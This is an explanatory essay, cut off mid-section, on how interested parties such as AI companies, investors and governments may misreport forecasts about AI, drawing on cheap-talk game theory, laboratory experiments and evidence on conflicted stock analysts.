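# Strategic misreporting of forecasts by interested parties in AI debates

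## What it means to misreport a forecast, and who has reason to

A forecast is a probability or a date that someone assigns to a future event. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often gain or lose from how others respond to the forecast, whether or not it comes true. A person or organization with such a stake is an interested party. For example, a founder who predicts rapid progress may be looking for investors, and a trade association that predicts very high compliance costs may be trying to defeat a bill. Strategic misreporting means stating a forecast that differs from the one you privately hold, in order to influence the audience.

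In September 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, said publicly that the most advanced AI models, including their own, were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, includes the question "What do they have to gain?" in its first sentence. The reporter, Garance Burke, suggested two answers: political goals ahead of the US midterm elections, and the money that AI companies and their investors stood to make from share listings.

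The financial explanation fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. Altman ruled out a 2026 listing for OpenAI in an interview published the same day as Amodei's warning (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

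We can usually work out what a speaker stands to gain, but it is much harder to tell whether the gain changed what they said. To do that, we have to distinguish between what the speaker believed, what they said and what then happened.

### Belief, report and outcome

Suppose a founder raising money for an AI company thinks there is a 30% chance that her system will pass an agreed test by the end of next year. She tells investors the chance is 60%. The system then passes the test by the deadline.

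The founder believed the probability of success was 0.30 and reported 0.60, and the outcome was 1 (a failure would count as 0). The misreport is report minus belief, or 0.30. The forecast error is report minus outcome, or −0.40. Investors can calculate the error but not the misreport, because they never see her belief. In this case the misreport even makes her look like a better forecaster, since an honest 30% would have been further from the outcome. If the system had failed, investors would know little more about her honesty, because a founder who sincerely believed 60% should expect to fail four times in ten.

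A pass is twice as likely if the system's real chance was 60% as it is if the real chance was 30%, so it is evidence that 60% was the better estimate. But it doesn't show what the founder believed. If she was too pessimistic about her own product, the number she made up may have been more accurate than her real forecast. Showing that she misreported would require evidence of her belief, such as an internal email in which she put the chance at 30%. Without that, one can't rule out that she had talked herself into the 60%. That would be a motivated belief, which is sincere but biased by what she wanted to be true, so stating it would not be misreporting.

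Misreporting is hard to detect in most public forecasts about AI because the speaker gives no number. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6–12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". The window closes in September 2027. If this hasn't happened by then, his "could" claim will not have been wrong, and if it has, he will look right whether he privately put the chance at 5% or 50%. The same problem applies to his earlier remark that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "could come as early as 2026", quoted by Barfield (2025) in *Startups and academics clash*, which uses AGI to mean human-or-better intelligence.

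### Calibration and bias

In *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, Randall (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue what their makers intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade at more than 10%. If humanity survives the decade, that outcome will be consistent with a forecast of 11%, and also with a forecast of one in a million. Even at higher probabilities, a single miss proves neither bias nor dishonesty, because an honest forecaster with excellent judgement who says 90% is still wrong one time in ten.

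Assessing calibration or bias requires many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 60% of the events given a 60% probability occur. Bias is an average error in one direction, measured as the mean of report minus outcome.

Suppose the founder makes her claim about twenty different tests, each time saying 60% when she believes 30%, and that her private beliefs are well calibrated. About six of the twenty claims will come true, so her bias is 0.60 − 0.30, or +0.30. A forecaster whose 60% forecasts were well calibrated would have six or fewer successes in twenty through bad luck less than 1% of the time. With three successes in ten forecasts, luck that bad or worse would occur about 5% of the time, which is only suggestive. With one forecast and no success, the figure is 40%.

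Those figures assume that forecasts succeed or fail independently, but AI forecasts from one speaker usually don't. If progress is slower than she expected, most of her forecasts will miss together, so twenty misses may be little more evidence than one.

With dates, the error is measured in years and the sign flips. Someone who predicts 2026 for an event that happens in 2029 has an error of minus three years, and a persistently negative error means predicting too early. Until the event happens, an analyst knows only the minimum size of the error. Dropping these open forecasts from the sample makes the most over-eager forecasters look more accurate than they are.

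A forecaster can be unbiased on average and still be poorly calibrated. For example, a forecaster might say 90% for things that happen 70% of the time and, equally often, 10% for things that happen 30% of the time. The errors cancel on average, but the forecaster is badly overconfident. Even when there is a bias, it isn't enough to establish the cause, because a liar and a sincere optimist can both have a bias of +0.30.

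### Three uses of a motivated forecast

The most familiar use of such forecasts is to raise money and recruit staff. Barfield noted that predictions of imminent AGI help companies justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy. In the same article, Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, said businesses have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". In September, Randall reported, Anthropic was considering a listing that would raise as much as $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company was also boasting of a $30 trillion market for its products, which is itself a forecast by an interested party. Engineers choosing an employer hear the same predictions as investors, and their early shares in a company are worth most if the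 predictions come true.

Interested parties also use forecasts to shape rules. Forecasts of danger can support regulation and forecasts of cost can oppose it, but companies also care about a rule's details. Amodei attached a three-step plan to his warning: outside evaluators embedded in every leading AI company, then common standards and limits on pace among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the embedded evaluators. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies appeared to be setting the terms of their own safety protocols. ABC News reported that President Donald Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and that his adviser David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". These statements are in effect forecasts of low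 risk, and they come from an administration that doesn't want new AI regulation.

A party that wants to avoid scrutiny usually has reason to forecast that its model is weak, the risk is small and inspection is unnecessary. A forecast of great danger can also deflect scrutiny if it concerns a different risk. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued in the same story that talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers that exist today, such as the military use of AI to kill people.

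### Who gains from which error

The entries below are inferences from each party's position. None of them is a finding that the party misreports.

| Party | The error that usually pays | When the opposite error pays |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Progress too fast, to draw capital and staff | Capability and danger too low, when inspection or a ban looms |
| Chip sellers | Progress and demand for computing too high | Capability too low, when governments weigh export limits |
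| Investors | Prospects too high for whatever they own | Prospects too low before they buy, or if they have bet on a fall |
| Safety organisations and their funders | Danger too high or too near, to draw donations and political attention | Danger too low, if they need access to the companies or own AI shares |
| Academic and media sceptics | Progress too slow, to favour rival research methods or please readers tired of hype | Present-day harms too high, if they study or report on those |
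| Trade associations | Cost of rules too high, risk too low | Cost too low, for a rule that members can meet and outsiders can't |
| Governments | Growth too high and risk too low, when the economy leans on AI | Danger or a rival country's progress too high, when they seek money or powers |

Real speakers don't fit neatly into these categories. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies run on, and in September it was in preliminary talks to put as much as $10 billion into Anthropic's share offering, according to Randall, which would make it an investor in its own customer. In early 2025, Barfield reported, Yann LeCun ruled out reaching human-level AI merely by making large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude) bigger. He took this sceptical position while he was chief AI scientist at Meta, an AI company. Over three-quarters of respondents to a survey by the Association for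 the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence agreed that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Some of them presumably work on other approaches, and so have a stake too. Governments may also acquire a stake, as Trump has struck deals with Silicon Valley firms that tie the US economy more closely to their success.

### One speaker, opposite pulls

A single speaker can also fall into both categories. Anthropic's public *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, is an example. On its cover, the company explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people its conduct affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI.

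Anthropic needs to look powerful to investors. It told them that its success depends in large part on building the best frontier models. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) points out that capabilities may then "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Anthropic would presumably rather look harmless to regulators, or at least careful. But looking careful has risks too. Anthropic warned that its safety stance could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Yet *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) judges that AI's enormous risk, combined with its enormous potential, is in some ways the company's main selling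 point.

Readers of the S-1 disagreed about which incentive had more influence on it. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages by Ortutay's count, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, and Mills called the filing "unusually candid". But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

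Both can be right, because Mills was comparing Anthropic with other companies that have gone public, while Mowshowitz seems to have been comparing the text with how large he thinks the danger is. Showing that Anthropic misreported its forecast would require comparing the text with what its leaders privately believe, which neither of them did. Securities law also requires companies to disclose their risks, so some of those 93 pages will reflect lawyers' caution more than anybody's forecast.

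### A motive is not evidence of misreporting

Every row of the table contains a motive for misreporting forecasts, so if we treated a motive as proof of misreporting, we would have to dismiss everyone in the AI debate.

Self-selection could also explain much of the pattern without any misreporting. Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI futures at Cambridge University, suggested to Barfield's news agency that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work at the companies pursuing them. Company forecasts would then lean towards fast progress, perhaps by a large and measurable amount, even if every forecaster stated exactly what they believed. Similar sorting presumably fills safety organisations with worried people and draws doubters elsewhere.

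Suspicious timing is weaker evidence of misreporting than it looks, because companies that warn often and raise money often will sooner or later do both in the same month, whatever they believe. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, pointed out in June that both companies had called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for listings within the same fortnight. Anthropic's spokesperson replied to the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. That is some evidence against the idea that the listing prompted the September warnings, though Anthropic needed investors in those years too.

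Apparent sacrifices are ambiguous in the same way. Altman gave safety as his reason for delaying OpenAI's listing. But the *New York Times* had already reported in June, as Ma recalled, that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting until 2027, and that SpaceX's share offering was a top consideration. SpaceX's shares had jumped at first and then tumbled. The delay is consistent with both sincere concern about safety and worry about the market.

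It isn't clear that the warnings helped Anthropic financially, because nobody knows what its shares would have fetched without them. AI-related shares fell around the world on the Monday after Amodei's essay, although the analyst Gil Luria doubted that investors would necessarily mind, because the companies weren't offering to stop buying computing power or training models. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, and they closed that day 17% above the offer price, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

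A critic can say a lot without accusing anyone of lying. Karpf observed that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. He allowed that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but still argued against letting him set the pace. This argument is about who should hold power, and it doesn't depend on what probability anyone privately believes.

A charge of misreporting depends on what the forecaster believed, so the evidence has to bear on belief. In the September case, a little evidence points towards sincerity. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, wrote when he resigned that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade, as Randall reported. He was accusing his former employers of gambling with people's lives, so he had no obvious reason to vouch for their honesty. But he was also trying to move an audience, and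 he was describing AI's builders in general, so his statement doesn't establish what probability Amodei or Altman had in mind.

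## Why listeners can trust an interested forecaster only in part

Listeners rarely know what an interested forecaster believes, but they don't have to ignore her. If they know which way she wants to push them, and roughly how far, they can work out how much of her forecast to believe. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s with simple models of a well-informed speaker and a listener who has to act. How much the listener should believe depends mostly on how much a false statement harms the speaker and on what the listener can check.

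### Cheap talk, worked through

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it doesn't in itself leave the speaker worse off and nobody can check it at the time. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In it, a sender knows something a receiver doesn't. She sends him a message, he chooses an action, and the action affects them both.

Suppose an AI company knows when its technology will reach some milestone. An investor knows only that this will happen within 30 years and considers every date equally likely. He wants to plan for the right date, but the company wants him to plan for a date 18 months too early, because he would then invest more. Each party's loss grows with the square of the gap between the date the investor plans for and the date that party prefers.

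In the model, the state t is a number between 0 and 1, where 0 means the milestone is 30 years away and 1 means it is arriving now. If the investor acts as though the state were a, he loses (a − t)² and the company loses (a − t − b)². The number b measures the conflict of interest. Here the company wants the investor to act as though the milestone were 18 months closer than it is. Eighteen months is a twentieth of 30 years, so b = 0.05.

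The company can't credibly announce the exact date. If the investor believed every announcement, a company ten years from the milestone would say eight and a half. If he added 18 months to whatever he heard, the company would say seven. No fixed correction works, because the company can offset it by naming an earlier date without penalty.

Vague messages can survive, though. Sobel and Crawford showed that in equilibrium, meaning that neither side could gain by changing strategy alone, the sender in effect reveals only which of several intervals the state lies in. The investor then plans for the middle of that interval. For this to be stable, a company whose state falls exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. Call the width of the lower interval w and the width of the upper one v. The company's ideal action lies b above the boundary, so it is w/2 +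 b from the lower midpoint and v/2 − b from the upper one. These distances are equal only if

$$v = w + 4b.$$

With b = 0.05, each interval must be 0.2 wider than the one below it. Three intervals fit if the lowest has a width of 0.133, which puts the boundaries at about 0.133 and 0.467. Four don't fit, because even if the lowest had no width, the other three would add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, which exceeds the total width of 1. A company at the lower boundary, 0.133, would like an action of 0.183. The lowest message produces an action of 0.067 and the middle one produces 0.300. Both are 0.117 away from 0.183, so the company is indifferent between the two messages, as the boundary requires.

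In years, the three messages look like this:

| Message | When the milestone will arrive | Date the investor plans for |
|---|---|---|
| "Soon" | Within 16 years | 8 years from now |
| "Later" | In 16 to 26 years | 21 years from now |
| "Much later" | In 26 to 30 years | 28 years from now |

Even with a conflict of interest of only 18 months, "soon" has to cover 16 years because the company is tempted to overuse it. If "soon" covered only the next five years, companies whose milestone was slightly further away would say it too. Saying "2029" instead of "soon" adds no information.

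The three messages still reduce the investor's typical error (the square root of his average squared error) from 8.7 years to 3.8. The investor's distrust also hurts the company. He is right on average, so the company never gets its 18 months, and it also suffers from his imprecise planning. It would do better if it could commit to telling the truth.

A larger conflict of interest leaves room for fewer messages. Even two messages work only if the upper interval is 4b wider than the lower one, which is impossible once b reaches 0.25 (seven and a half years in this example). The only equilibrium left is the one economists call babbling, in which the messages are unrelated to the facts and the listener ignores them. Babbling is also an equilibrium when b is small, because a company that nobody listens to has no reason to choose its words carefully. The investor can therefore hope for at most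 the three messages and may learn less.

### When lying has a cost

In practice, lying often has downsides for the speaker. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, lists penalties after an audit, the effort of falsifying figures and a dislike of lying. When he added these downsides to the model, the speaker almost always exaggerated, but the listener expected this and wasn't systematically deceived.

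If dates have no upper or lower limit, and lying adds k times the square of the lie in years to the company's loss, then in equilibrium the company exaggerates by b/k years. With b = 1.5 and k = 0.5, it always names a date three years too early, and the investor adds three years and recovers the truth exactly. The company gains nothing from exaggerating, and lying still adds to its loss. But it can't stop on its own, because the investor would take an honest "ten years" to mean thirteen.

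The size of an exaggeration is a poor guide to how much information a forecast contains. Halving k would double the exaggeration, but the investor would still learn the exact date if he knew k had changed. Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani showed in 2007 that a speaker can reveal everything even if lying costs are tiny, as long as she has unlimited room to exaggerate.

Speakers can usually exaggerate only so far. A company can't forecast a milestone for a date before today, so companies that are close to reaching it run out of earlier dates and end up making the same claim. Kartik finds this bunching at the most extreme claim however strong the deterrents to lying are, although strong deterrents keep the group small. If AI forecasts work this way, listeners should find it easier to infer what a speaker believes from "fifteen years" than from "next year".

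Naive listeners have a similar effect. Suppose lying carries no penalty, but a quarter of the audience takes every forecast literally. The company then exaggerates by b divided by the naive share, which is six years. It stops there only because a larger exaggeration would make the naive quarter plan for a date earlier than even the company wants. The other listeners add six years and learn the truth. The same exaggerated forecast can therefore inform experts while badly misleading the public, and the exaggeration grows as the naive share shrinks.

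### Evidence that listeners can check

Some information can be withheld but not faked. Kartik traces the study of such cases to work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. The predicted outcome is nearly the opposite of that for cheap talk. In lecture slides by Frechette (2017), cheap talk ends in babbling, while verifiable disclosure ends with the speaker revealing everything. According to Kartik, this contrast holds when the conflict of interest is large.

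Investors' scepticism about silence pushes companies to disclose their results. Suppose AI companies have tested their models on a benchmark, their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and outsiders can verify any score a company publishes. If investors assume that a silent company has an average score of 50, every company above 50 will publish. The remaining silent companies then average 25, so those above 25 publish too. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain by publishing.

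The argument requires investors to know that a score exists and that the company wants it to look high. It also requires that the company have no other good reason to withhold the score. A company may stay silent to keep a trade secret or a security vulnerability hidden, and investors who know this can't assume that silence means a bad score.

Nobody can verify today a company's forecast that a system will arrive in 2035. But the company presumably bases the forecast on something, such as test results or the performance of an unreleased model, and outsiders could check some of that evidence now. Listeners may learn more by asking for it than by asking for a more precise date.

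### A second interested forecaster

Whether a second biased forecaster helps depends on which way the two lean. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) shows this for a decision maker who consults two experts with the same information. If both experts want to push him in the same direction, the second never helps. If they want to push him in opposite directions, consulting both always beats consulting one, although a "cabinet of extremists" is worthless. According to the published version (2001), an extended debate with rebuttals may even bring out the whole truth.

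By this logic, an investor who has heard one AI company predict rapid progress learns little from a second company with the same stake. He would learn more from someone who gains when investors underestimate progress, such as a sceptic with a rival research programme. But the model probably understates the value of the second company's forecast, because real companies run different experiments and don't share all the results.

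Laboratory evidence on competing speakers is mixed. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that receivers could extract more information from two senders when the question had two parts. In theory, each sender can then be truthful about a different part. But in Minozzi and Woon (2016), *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, two senders competed and the receiver didn't know what either wanted. Over time, the senders exaggerated more and communication broke down. The AI debate seems closer to this second set-up because speakers' stakes are often unclear.

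### Forecasters who want to look accurate

In all the models so far, the forecaster cares about what the listener does. Many forecasters care at least as much about their own reputation. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) showed that this concern generally doesn't keep them honest.

An honest forecaster combines what everybody knows with what only she knows. Suppose the public information about some quantity x follows a normal distribution with mean μ and precision ν, where precision is one divided by the variance. She also has a private signal s, which equals x plus random noise and has precision τ. Her honest forecast is

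$$h = \frac{\tau}{\tau+\nu}\,s + \frac{\nu}{\tau+\nu}\,\mu.$$

If the consensus date for a milestone is 2040, a forecaster's own research points to 2030, and the two estimates are equally precise, she should forecast 2035.

Now suppose the audience will judge her talent after the milestone arrives, by how close her private signal was to the actual date. If she reports 2035 and people assume she is honest, they will infer that her signal was 2030. But she expects the milestone in about 2035, so she reports 2037.5 to make them infer a signal of 2035 instead. She shades her forecast towards the consensus to look better informed than she is. In general she squares the weight on her own signal, which here falls from a half to a quarter.

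A rational audience would see through this. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that no equilibrium then exists in which she fully reveals her signal. They found one in which she says only whether it lies above or below the consensus. If the consensus is 2040 with a standard deviation of ten years, "earlier" implies a best estimate of about 2034 and "later" one of about 2046. These estimates are right on average, so no shading remains, but a forecaster whose research points to 2039 gives the same message as one whose research points to 2020. The two economists mention a report in *The Economist* that London dustmen, who presumably had no forecasting reputation to protect, had forecast economic variables surprisingly well.

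*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that this failure of honesty occurs for almost any way in which a continuous signal might depend on talent and on the facts, not just when the signal is normally distributed. The direction of the distortion is less robust. Forecasters who know how good they are may want to exaggerate their differences from the consensus, because talented people have more reason to hold unusual views.

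Contests push forecasters away from the consensus too. Suppose a prize goes to whoever comes closest, and that those who tie must share it. If everyone is honest, forecasts cluster around 2040. A forecaster who moves slightly further from the cluster than her honest 2035 barely reduces her chance of being right, but she would share the prize with fewer rivals. With a very large number of contestants, the equilibrium weight on her own signal is

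$$C = \frac{\sqrt{\tau^2+4\nu\tau}-\tau}{2\nu}.$$

If the two precisions are equal, C is 0.618 instead of the 0.5 of an honest forecast, and she says about 2033.8. Readers who know the rules can undo the exaggeration and recover her honest forecast, but those who take the published forecasts literally will think experts disagree more than they do.

Most forecasters presumably face a mix of these incentives. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combined them in one model and found that forecasters report honestly only if the two pressures cancel. When concern for reputation is very strong, the forecasts become coarse again. Neither pressure makes forecasts too early or too late on average, because each changes only how far a forecaster strays from the consensus. A persistent bias towards early dates therefore needs another explanation, such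 as the forecaster's stake in what the audience does or an honest mistake.

### What people do in the laboratory

Economists can test these models in the laboratory, where they know what the speaker knows. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, paired participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer showed the sender one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The sender gave the receiver a message about it, and the receiver picked an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the number, while the sender earned most if the action exceeded the number by a gap d, which both players knew.

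The table compares the correlations Cai and Wang observed with those in the most informative equilibrium. A correlation of 1 would mean that no information was lost, and 0 would mean babbling.

| Gap d | Rounds of play | Number and message (predicted / actual) | Message and action (predicted / actual) | Number and action (predicted / actual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
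| 1.2 | 70 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 |
| 2 | 390 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
| 4 | 580 | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, a larger gap between the sender's and receiver's interests reduced communication. But except at the smallest gap, senders revealed more, and receivers trusted them more, than the equilibrium predicts. At a gap of 4, where the theory predicts that messages carry no information, the true number averaged 3.25 when senders reported "5", so the message was inflated but still informative.

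Receivers did not benefit from that extra trust. At a gap of 4, they earned an average of 65.8 points per round, when they could have expected 71.6 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Senders earned 36.9, compared with an expected 29.5 if receivers had ignored them. Some receivers took messages at face value, and one session of 31 rounds showed no clear sign of learning. So even when an interested speaker's words contain information, listeners may not gain by using them unless they correct for the exaggeration by about the right amount.

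Numeric messages may encourage exaggeration, so Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, let some senders write free text instead. Their 74 participants played with targets between −100 and 100, and senders wanted receivers to choose actions either 40 or 80 points above the target. The correlation between target and action was 0.64 with free text and 0.47 with numbers. Free text made overcommunication stronger, and senders gained more from it than receivers did. Lafky, Lai and Lim describe two explanations for overcommunication in general: people may dislike lying, or they may think only a step or two ahead about how others will read them. The distinction matters for AI forecasts because a professional communications team presumably thinks further ahead than a student with a few minutes to decide.

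In an experiment with 94 participants, people were less forthcoming when their reputation was at stake (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022, *Looking into Crystal Balls*). The game used balls with a coloured shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange. A reporter saw the shell and announced a colour. Half the time the ball came from an informative urn, where shell and core always matched. Otherwise, the shell was unrelated to the core. An evaluator then saw the core and estimated the chance that the urn was informative, and the reporter's pay rose with that estimate. Reporters could call an orange shell blue, but had to report a blue shell truthfully.

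In one version of the game, six in ten cores were blue. An orange shell made an orange core more likely than not, so honesty could be an equilibrium. In the other version, eight in ten were blue, and a blue core remained more likely (57%) even after an orange shell, so reporters who saw orange did better by hiding it. Participants with some experience of the game planned to tell the truth 49% of the time in the first version and 37% in the second. As the theory predicts, they were more willing to contradict the common view when it was weaker, but they often hid their evidence even in the first version, where honesty could be an equilibrium.

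The evaluators made this harder to fix because they behaved as though reporters were more honest in the second version, when reporters were in fact less honest. When a blue report turned out to be wrong in that version, evaluators put the chance of an informative urn at 30% on average, but 44% would have been correct given how reporters behaved. In a separate treatment, 47 people reported to computers that took every report as honest. This raised the share of truthful plans by 17 percentage points in the first version, where honesty was already in reporters' interest, but didn't change it significantly in the second.

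### How well the models fit AI forecasts

In these experiments participants learned the right answer within minutes. Someone who forecasts an AI development for 2045 may have retired by then, so concern for her reputation for accuracy can't do much to keep her honest. Until then, audiences have to judge her by something else, perhaps by whether she sounds like other people they respect. Meloso and colleagues found more honesty when the common view was weak, but that finding may not apply to a subject as uncertain as AI, because their evaluators always learned the right answer.

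A vague forecast, such as one that says something "could" happen, can hardly ever be proved wrong, so the speaker risks almost nothing by lying and the forecast is cheap talk. An exact, checkable claim deserves more trust, partly because the speaker can be shown to be wrong.

The cheap-talk models also assume that the sender knows the truth and the receiver knows the sender's bias. AI companies know things that outsiders don't, such as how an unreleased model performs, but nobody knows when AGI will arrive. In the example above, the investor could interpret "soon" only because he knew that the company wanted to shift his estimate by 18 months. He would have believed any date the company gave if he had thought the figure was zero, and ignored even an informative message if he had thought it was eight years.

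Ottaviani and Sørensen's basic model assumes that forecasters don't care what investors do with a forecast and can't affect the outcome. Both assumptions often fail in AI. A forecast of rapid progress can attract money that pays for more computing power, which may bring the milestone closer. The model also requires a single consensus, whereas AI researchers, investors and the general public can hold quite different views. A date that looks bold to one group may look conventional to another, so it isn't obvious which way a forecaster who wants to blend in would shift her reported date.

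The standard model has one listener, but most public statements about AI have several. *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008) extends the model to that case. For example, investors and regulators read the same S-1 filing, and a company may want to push them in opposite directions, in which case no single value of b describes its conflict of interest with its readers.

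## How large the bias is in financial and government forecasts

To correct an interested party's forecast, a listener needs to know roughly how large the bias usually is. Too few AI forecasts have known outcomes to estimate this. But stock analysts, economists and finance ministries have made thousands of similar forecasts, and most of the outcomes were known within a few years, so researchers could compare forecasters who had a large stake with those who had a smaller one.

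### Analysts whose banks sold the shares

When a company first sells shares to the public, an investment bank acts as underwriter, setting the price and finding buyers. The same bank's analysts later tell investors whether the shares are worth buying. The bank wants more business from the company, so it has a reason to discourage its analysts from criticising it. In 1992 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a Morgan Stanley memo that set out the aim that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

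Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, followed 391 US companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. In their first year as public companies, they received 112 "buy" recommendations from analysts at the lead underwriter and 102 from analysts elsewhere. Because a "buy" is not a numerical forecast, it can be judged only by how the shares performed afterward. Over the next 12 months, the underwriters' picks did 5.3 percentage points worse than companies of similar size, while the other analysts' picks did 13.1 points better. The gap is 18.4 points, or 15.5 after adjusting for company size, industry and timing.

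Better information about clients doesn't explain the gap, because it should have made the underwriters' picks do better than other analysts' picks. Differences in skill don't explain it either, because 12 of the 14 largest underwriters did better when they recommended companies that another bank had taken public than when they recommended their own clients. If each bank had been equally likely to do better on either group, 12 or more of the 14 would have done better on other banks' clients less than 1% of the time.

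Selection is harder to rule out. A company presumably prefers the bank that thinks most highly of it, and the most enthusiastic of several honest banks will often be too enthusiastic. Its analysts would then overrate their own clients while reporting what they believe. Michaely and Womack concede that their data can't decisively separate this from a conflict of interest, so they asked 26 finance professionals which explanation they found more convincing. All 13 investment managers and 10 of the 13 investment bankers chose the conflict of interest. The bankers' answers are some evidence because they reflect badly on their own trade, but the survey was small and recorded only opinions.

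The underwriters' picks had also fallen by 1.6 points relative to similar companies in the 30 trading days before the recommendation, while the other picks had risen by 4.1. That looks like an attempt to prop up a client's share price, but an analyst who sincerely thought the shares were worth $18 would also see them as a bargain at $14.

### Two analysts, one company

Comparing two analysts' views of the same company at about the same time deals better with selection. Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, did this for publicly traded companies that sold more shares between 1989 and 1994. They paired the last forecast before the sale from the lead underwriter's analyst with the one closest in time from an analyst whose bank had no underwriting tie to the company.

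| Forecast | Pairs | Underwriter's analyst | Unaffiliated analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings this year, as % of share price | 775 | 7.04 | 7.09 |
| Earnings next year, as % of share price | 745 | 9.88 | 9.80 |
| Annual earnings growth over five years, % | 467 | 21.29 | 20.73 |
| Recommendation (1 = strong buy, 5 = strong sell) | 436 | 1.74 | 2.10 |

The underwriters' analysts were no more optimistic than unaffiliated analysts about earnings in the next two years. They were slightly more optimistic about five-year growth and much more optimistic in their recommendations, 80% of which were "buy" or "strong buy", compared with 61% for the unaffiliated analysts. Investors can check an earnings forecast within a year or so. A growth forecast takes five years to check, and a recommendation often doesn't state a time period or an expected return.

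An earlier study by Dechow, Hutton and Sloan, which didn't match forecasts by company, found a gap of about 4 percentage points in growth forecasts. Lin and McNichols did match by company and found a gap of 0.56 points. They suspect that underwriters' analysts cover more small companies, which tend to grow faster. If so, most of the apparent bias in the earlier study came from which companies the analysts covered.

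Even matched pairs can't show why two analysts disagree, because the company may have chosen its bank for the analyst's favourable long-term view. Share prices provide a clue. In the year after the sale, they fell by about 0.7% over three days after a "hold" from an unaffiliated analyst, and by about 2.8% after a "hold" from the underwriter's analyst. Investors apparently suspected that the underwriter's analyst meant "sell". They reacted to "buy" recommendations from both groups in much the same way, which is hard to explain if the underwriters' analysts were just more enthusiastic in general.

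O'Brien, McNichols and Lin (2005), in *Analyst Impartiality and Investment Banking Relationships*, looked instead at how quickly analysts revised their recommendations. Analysts with banking ties were slower than others to downgrade a company and faster to upgrade it from "hold". Selection can explain why an analyst starts with a high opinion of a client, but it gives her less reason to react slowly to bad news. The slow downgrades are therefore probably the best evidence that selection isn't the whole explanation, although a sincere enthusiast might also be slow to accept bad news.

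Following the biased advice didn't always cost investors money. Lin and McNichols measured returns for as long as each recommendation stood, up to 250 trading days, and found no significant difference between conflicted and independent analysts. The companies they studied already had a trading history, so investors had more to go on than in a first share sale. They also compared recommendations on the same set of companies, so their result doesn't capture any harm from recommending the wrong companies. *Conflict or Credibility* argues that conflicted research helped the market, because it signalled good inside news that companies couldn't safely publish. That is hard to reconcile with the poor returns Michaely and Womack found.

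Both comparisons probably understate the total bias, since unaffiliated analysts have reasons for optimism too. Their employers earn commissions when clients trade, and many want to win the company's future business. Of the 360 recommendations that Michaely and Womack collected, only three were "sell".

### Employers reward optimism

Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, studied analysts' career incentives using the earnings forecasts and job moves of about 12,000 analysts from 1983 to 2000. For each analyst, they calculated how accurate her forecasts had been over three years, compared with those of others covering the same companies, and how often her forecasts had been above the average. They then checked whether she moved to or from one of the ten most prestigious brokerage houses.

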